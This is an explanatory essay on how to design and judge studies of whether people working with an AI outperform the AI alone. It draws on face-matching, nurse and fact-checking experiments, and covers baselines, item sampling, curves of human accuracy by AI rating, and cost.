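Reporting results by block needs no extra data, but the items must appear in random order, or a block may look better because its items are easier. The experimenter should compare the team's accuracy in each block with the AI's accuracy on the same items. Dividing 30 items into three equal blocks makes the standard error of each block's result about 1.7 times as large as for the whole session, because each block contains a third of the judgements.

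A final block without AI shows whether people can still do the task unaided. It needs a comparison group that judges the same number of items without ever seeing the AI, because practice and tiredness affect everyone. If the experimenter assigns people to the groups at random, a difference in the final block is good evidence that using the AI changed their skill. The colonoscopy studies lacked this comparison. Randomising days or patients doesn't provide it, since every endoscopist still uses the AI.

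In a study lasting months, researchers should repeat the human-alone measurement rather than rely on one taken at the start. Staff could judge a few recorded cases with known answers every week, which also avoids withholding the AI from real patients. Small changes take many cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, a study needs about 1,370 cases in each period, even if every case is independent. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists performed only 476 colonoscopies in their last phase.

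The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know what would happen if the AI failed tomorrow should test its current staff without it. It should compare staff working with the AI to similar staff who never used it if it wants to know whether adopting the AI improved care. If it used its current staff without the AI as the baseline for that comparison, it would count any skill they had lost as a benefit of the AI.

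People also drop out of longer studies. If those who find the AI useless leave first, the average will rise even if nobody improves. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the early results using only the people who stayed to the end.

Finally, the experimenter has to decide whether the model may change during the study. Keeping one version throughout shows most clearly how people learn, but a commercial AI may change several times a year. If staff will face updates, the study can include a planned one, with some participants staying on the old version for comparison. The report should then give the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, along with team accuracy in each block before and after the change. The study should continue until accuracy levels off again, because just after an update people may still be following rules they learned for the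 old model.

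## Judging whether a result will hold in use

A hospital manager who reads that doctors and an AI achieved complementarity in a study wants to know whether the hospital's own doctors would achieve it too. No published study will match the hospital in every respect, so the manager has to work out which differences matter and whether each one makes complementarity more or less likely. Researchers can do the same check before collecting data, while they can still change the study.

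1. Describe the intended use. Write down who will make the decisions, on which cases, with which AI, what they will learn about the outcomes, and over what period. Note whether the AI could decide alone, which settles the baseline.
2. Put the study's choices next to that description.
3. Mark the likely direction of each difference. It may make the team look better than it would be in use, or worse, or it may be impossible to tell.
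4. Recompute what the published figures allow. Reweight the results to the local mix of cases, put the local AI's accuracy into the break-even formula, and replace the study's human baseline with that of local staff.
5. Decide which claim survives.

Writing down the use first makes it harder to pick one that suits the result. Counting the marks in step 3 isn't enough, because one large difference, such as an AI that is now 98% accurate, can outweigh five small ones. The marks help most when they agree. If every difference makes complementarity harder to find in the study than in use, and the study found it anyway, the finding is more likely to hold than its size alone would suggest. If some differences make it harder to find and others make it easier, often the most one can conclude is that complementarity occurred with those people, that AI and those items.

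| Design choice | How it can create complementarity | How it can hide it | What to look for in the methods section | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | People are already ahead of the AI | The AI is far ahead | Why the researchers chose the task; both standalone accuracies | Measure both accuracies on local work |
| AI accuracy | Researchers removed items the AI got right | The AI makes too few errors to correct | Screening rules; accuracy before and after filtering | Report team accuracy separately where the AI is right and wrong |
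| Simulated errors | Errors fall on items people find easy | Errors fall on items people find hard | Who or what chose the wrong answers | Replay a working model's output |
| Items | Extra cases of the kind people handle well | Extra cases of the kind the AI handles well | Number of items, prevalence, exclusions | Sample real cases, or reweight |
| Participants | People have records that the AI could also have had | Novices replace experts, or experts lack their usual records | Recruitment; what the human and the AI could each see | Test some real users with their usual records |
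| Feedback | Participants get instant answers that staff never would | Participants get no answers where staff would | What appeared after each item | Copy the workplace |
| Length | The session ends before complacency sets in | The session ends before people learn the AI's weaknesses | Items per person; practice; results by block | Report blocks; test again later |

### Applying the procedure to face matching

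The face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues come close to the question of whether border officers should see a face-recognition model's result before they judge if a traveller matches a passport photograph.

In the first experiment, 94 people, nearly all living in Germany and recruited through universities, judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person. They judged 192 pairs in four blocks of 48, one without AI and three with the same model's verdicts. They were told that the model was 95% accurate in one of those three blocks, that it was 70% accurate in another, and nothing about its accuracy in the third. It was right on 92.7% of the pairs. The published regression implies that people averaged about 87% without the AI and 89% to 90% with it, so the AI improved their accuracy (augmentation), but they did not outperform it (no complementarity). The second experiment varied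 how many pairs were mismatches (two different people), and the third added a score for how similar the model found the two faces, which raised accuracy by 1.13 points. The average participant with advice did not beat the AI in any of the experiments.

| | Border control | Experiments | Likely effect on the comparison with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Passport officers | Students and online participants | Probably small, since earlier research found officers no better on average |
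| Photographs | Up to ten years old | Taken minutes apart, men only | Harder for both in use, so unclear |
| Impostors | Rare | 50% of pairs in the first experiment; 50%, 10% and 5% in the second | Changes which errors matter |
| AI | The agency's current system | Facenet, an open model from 2015 | Flatters the team if the agency's AI is better |
| Feedback | Officers seldom hear about impostors they missed | None | Little difference |
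| Period | Whole shifts | One session with breaks | Flatters the team if tired officers check less |
| Stakes | Serious | No penalty for errors | May understate how carefully officers check |

People were 19.3 percentage points more accurate when the model was right than when it was wrong. Together with the averages, this difference gives a $C$ of about 0.91 and a $D$ of about 0.72, so the break-even accuracy is about 0.89. The model's accuracy was above that point, and a better model's would be further above it unless the agency's officers became much more willing to accept correct verdicts.

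Accuracy is as poor a measure at a border as in breast screening. The model rejected 8 of about 100 matching pairs and accepted 6 of about 100 mismatches. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 travellers were impostors, the model would catch about 94 of them and stop about 8,000 genuine travellers. The agency would presumably set the model's threshold differently, so it needs both its officers' and the model's error rates, reported separately for matches and mismatches.

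In use, people who see a strong model's verdict and then decide for themselves will probably still do worse on average than the model. The most important difference from the experiment, a better AI, makes this more likely. The results don't support a recommendation to hide the AI's accuracy from officers. People did best when they read nothing about its accuracy, but the three conditions with AI did not differ significantly.

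### Did some individuals really beat the AI?

Kokje and colleagues also counted the people who scored higher than the AI. In the first experiment, 30 of the 94 did so when they read that the AI was 95% accurate, 31 when they read 70%, and 40 when they read nothing about its accuracy. The first two counts are weak evidence that the average hid complementarity, because 30 people also outscored the AI in the block without advice. The count of 40 is stronger evidence, but if it and the no-advice count came from separate groups of people, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The same people served in both blocks, so a proper test needs their individual scores.

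Luck could explain many of the high scores. With 48 pairs in a block, a person needed 45 right answers to exceed 92.7%. If all pairs are equally hard, someone whose long-run accuracy is 90% will get at least 45 right 28% of the time. Among 94 such people, about 26 would appear to beat the AI even though none of them is more accurate than it in the long run.

Luck explains only some of these high scores. If everyone had the average unaided ability of about 87%, only about 11 people would have reached 45 without advice, but 30 did, so some people must be considerably better than others at matching faces. The regression's estimate of how much people differ implies that about 13 of the 94 had a long-run unaided accuracy above the AI's. With advice, the number rises to between 20 and 27, compared with observed counts of 30 to 40. So some individuals probably exceed this AI, but fewer than the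 observed counts suggest.

The third experiment is better evidence because each condition had 80 pairs, which reduces the effect of chance. Someone with 90% accuracy would beat the AI only 18% of the time, so about 13 of 75 such people would be expected to beat it. The actual numbers were 26 with the plain verdict and 33 with the similarity score. But this experiment had no block without advice, so we can't tell whether those people needed the AI.

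To achieve complementarity, these people would also have to beat their own unaided accuracy. The 20 to 27 people would do so if advice helped everyone equally, as the regression assumes. That is doubtful for the best face matchers, because good advice can raise their accuracy only a little, while bad advice can lower it a lot. Carragher and colleagues (2024), cited by Kokje and colleagues, found that people who equalled or beat the AI when they had its advice had also been more accurate than other participants without it. A convincing test would select the high scorers on half of the pairs, then use the other half to compare their aided accuracy with their unaided accuracy and the AI's.

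### Treating items as a random sample

In the second experiment, 13 of 78 people beat the AI when half of the face pairs were mismatches, compared with 26 when 10% were and 29 when 5% were. The blocks with few mismatches may have been easier, because each condition used different pairs and people found mismatches harder than matches. The increase is therefore not enough to conclude that teams do better when mismatches are rare.

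The items in an experiment can matter more than the participants. In the first experiment, the variance in difficulty between face pairs was about four times the variance in ability between participants (1.42 versus 0.34 on the regression's log-odds scale). Face pairs also varied more than participants in the other two experiments.

An analysis that treats the items as fixed, like the one of the 15 houses, supports conclusions only about those items. An analysis that treats them as a random sample asks what would happen with other items of the same kind, which is what anyone planning to use the AI wants to know. If $n$ people each judge the same $k$ items, the uncertainty in the average difference between the team and the AI is roughly

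$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nk}$$

The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variation between items, the variation between people, and the remaining variation. Recruiting more people shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

Suppose 200 people judge the same 20 items with help from an AI that is right on 16 of them. Their final answers are right 95% of the time on those 16 items, and 90%, 80%, 10% and 10% of the time on the four the AI gets wrong. Overall, they are right 85.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone. With 4,000 judgements, an analysis that ignores which item each judgement is about gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, which makes the 5.5-point gain look certain.

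But the whole result depends on two items. If the designer had picked two other AI errors that people catch only 10% of the time, the team would have scored 78%, two points below the AI. Treating the items as a sample gives a standard error of about 6.2 points, ten times as large as when they are treated as fixed, and the gain is no longer distinguishable from zero.

Kokje and colleagues treated face pairs as a random sample, but their second experiment included only nine wrong AI verdicts, too few to estimate the effect of an error precisely. A wrong verdict multiplied participants' odds of answering correctly by 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.76, so the true effect could be anywhere from very large to modest.

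A reader without the raw data can still check how many distinct items the study used, and especially how many distinct AI errors. If the study reports results for each item, the reader can drop each item in turn to see whether the result depends on one or two of them. Experimenters can draw different items for each participant from a large pool without collecting more judgements. Treating items as fixed is reasonable only when the claim is about those particular items, for example in a demonstration that people can catch a certain kind of mistake.

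### Estimating a curve

Researchers can make their results easier to apply to other AIs and mixes of cases by measuring how team performance varies with conditions.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University use Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform when the AI does well, moderately and badly. They plot the results on joint performance graphs, which *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes as the basis of the method. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that their largest test involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

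In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey and colleagues report that nurses performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well nurses separated emergencies from other patients, so a loss of more than 100% means that misleading predictions made them more worried about the patients who were fine than about the emergencies. The notes hardly changed these results. Bad predictions also cancelled out the nurses' advantage on some cases that were easy for them but hard for the AI, which should have been ideal for complementarity.

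A hospital could weight such a curve by how often its own AI does well or badly. If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, and we used the midpoint of each range, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. Morey and colleagues would object to relying on that average alone, because it can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

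The percentages use nurses alone as the baseline, so they measure augmentation. The researchers see the 462 participants as a reason for high confidence, since most of their earlier tests had 20 to 30. But the test has only ten cases, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a bad prediction from the effects of other features of the patients who received one.

Abdullah Almaatouq, who co-wrote the 2024 meta-analysis, and colleagues propose a broader remedy called integrative experiment design in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (2022). Researchers first define the space of possible experiments by listing the ways those experiments could differ. They then sample many experiments from that space, run them under a common protocol, and fit a model that predicts the results of experiments they haven't run. They run new experiments to check the predictions and find where the model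 needs more data.

For complementarity, the dimensions could include the accuracy gap, the error correlation, prevalence, feedback and session length. Six dimensions with four settings each give 4,096 experiments, which is too many to run, but a few hundred small ones might show how the accuracy gap and feedback interact. A meta-analysis of studies that differ in many ways at once can't show this well. The approach still depends on who chooses the dimensions. If nobody includes time pressure, the model can't predict its effect.

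### Predicting designs that nobody has run

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use one curve to predict the accuracy of ways of combining people and AI that they have not tried. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. Their method applies to yes-or-no decisions:

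1. Calibrate the AI, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true.
2. Show people these ratings and measure $V(x)$, the share of cases they get right when the rating is $x$.
3. Find out how often each rating occurs among the cases in real use.
4. For any proposed design, look up $V(x)$ for the ratings people would see, use the AI's own accuracy for the cases it would decide alone, and average over all the cases.

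The AI's own accuracy at rating $x$ is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. A designer who may automate some decisions should therefore give people the cases where $V(x)$ is higher than the AI's own accuracy.

Researchers tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements drawn at random from a pool of 41,969, with ratings from GPT-4o. When the rating was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it was 0.81, people were right 79% of the time and would have done better by accepting the AI's answer. People were the better choice for ratings between 0.33 and 0.69. In September, new participants tried five designs, and the AI alone scored 73.3%.

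| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its rating | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its rating | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact rating | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three ratings (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
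| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best design divided the cases between people and the AI, and showed people the AI's rating on their share. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing up the cases, since showing the ratings added only 0.2 points. When people saw every rating and made every decision, as in the standard experiment on complementarity, they scored a point below the AI. The standard experiment would therefore have shown no complementarity with the same people and the same AI.

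Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The method did especially well on the three-rating design, where a simpler prediction from people's unaided answers would have failed. That prediction would have been 61% accuracy on statements with the low rating and 74% on those with the high one. The curve predicted 73% and 79%, and people scored 73% and 78%.

The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the rating they see. A rating of 0.7 must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI rated the statement 0.7 or the designer pooled statements rated 0.5 and 0.9 and showed 0.7 for all of them. This is false if statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people, and Agarwal and colleagues think this overlap explains why unaided people did better than predicted. Together, the five results differed from the July predictions by more than chance would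 usually produce ($p = 0.01$), so the assumption is useful but not exactly right. People's and the AI's judgements were only weakly correlated here, at 0.20 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones. The method could do worse on tasks such as reading scans, where people and AI examine the same image.

The curve also depends on the participants and the conditions they worked under. They did one session, learned the correct answer after every statement and could search the web. An organisation whose fact-checkers work under other conditions would need to measure its own curve.

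Where the curve does apply, researchers can use it to estimate what a new AI would change without running another experiment on people. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's ratings with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, and assumed that people would respond to each rating exactly as before. The best design would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The complementarity they measured in 2024 would therefore almost vanish.

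### Reporting validity, updates and cost

That result shows why researchers need more than a team score to claim complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes a checklist of what researchers and operators should report. It includes task validity, which is whether the labels and the measured outcome suit the decision people have to make. For instance, a model that predicts new arrests may be a poor guide to new crimes. The checklist also covers how stable the gain is over time, which version of the AI produced it, and what would trigger a new evaluation after an update.

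The paper also proposes subtracting the cost of the gain:

$$\text{net gain} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

Here $\Delta$ is the team's improvement over its better member, $c is the cost of the team's work, and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the organisation would accept. In the best design in the fact-checking experiment, people spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated statements as zero. A hundred statements therefore took about 33 minutes and produced 1.6 more correct answers than the AI alone, so each extra correct answer took roughly 21 minutes of work. A newspaper might spend that long to avoid printing a falsehood, while a platform with millions of posts to check might not.

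The main objection to all these remedies is how much money and time they take. Morey and colleagues concede in AI Frontiers that their tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an AI alone, and take considerable expertise. Estimating the fact-checking curve took 45,030 judgements, and the payments for correct answers alone would have been about $11,600. At the $7.50 to $13 per patient that radiologists received in the chest X-ray experiment, the same number of judgements would cost about $340,000 to $590,000. The AI may also be out of date by the time such a study is finished.

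This is a strong argument against requiring a full curve for every tool, but a weaker one against checking at all, because auditing a published study takes only a few hours of reading. Measuring the accuracy of the AI alone and of unaided staff on 200 local cases takes little longer, and can show early on whether a trial is worthwhile. If the AI gets 196 cases right and unaided staff get only two of its four errors right, the room for gain is about one percentage point and, allowing for chance, is unlikely to exceed 3.6. In that case, an organisation that cares only about accuracy and is allowed to let the AI decide alone has no reason to pay for a trial of AI advice.

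Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can estimate $V(x)$ from past decisions alone if staff saw the AI's full rating each time. A hospital with such records could draw its own curve without running an experiment, though only from cases where it later learned the right answer.
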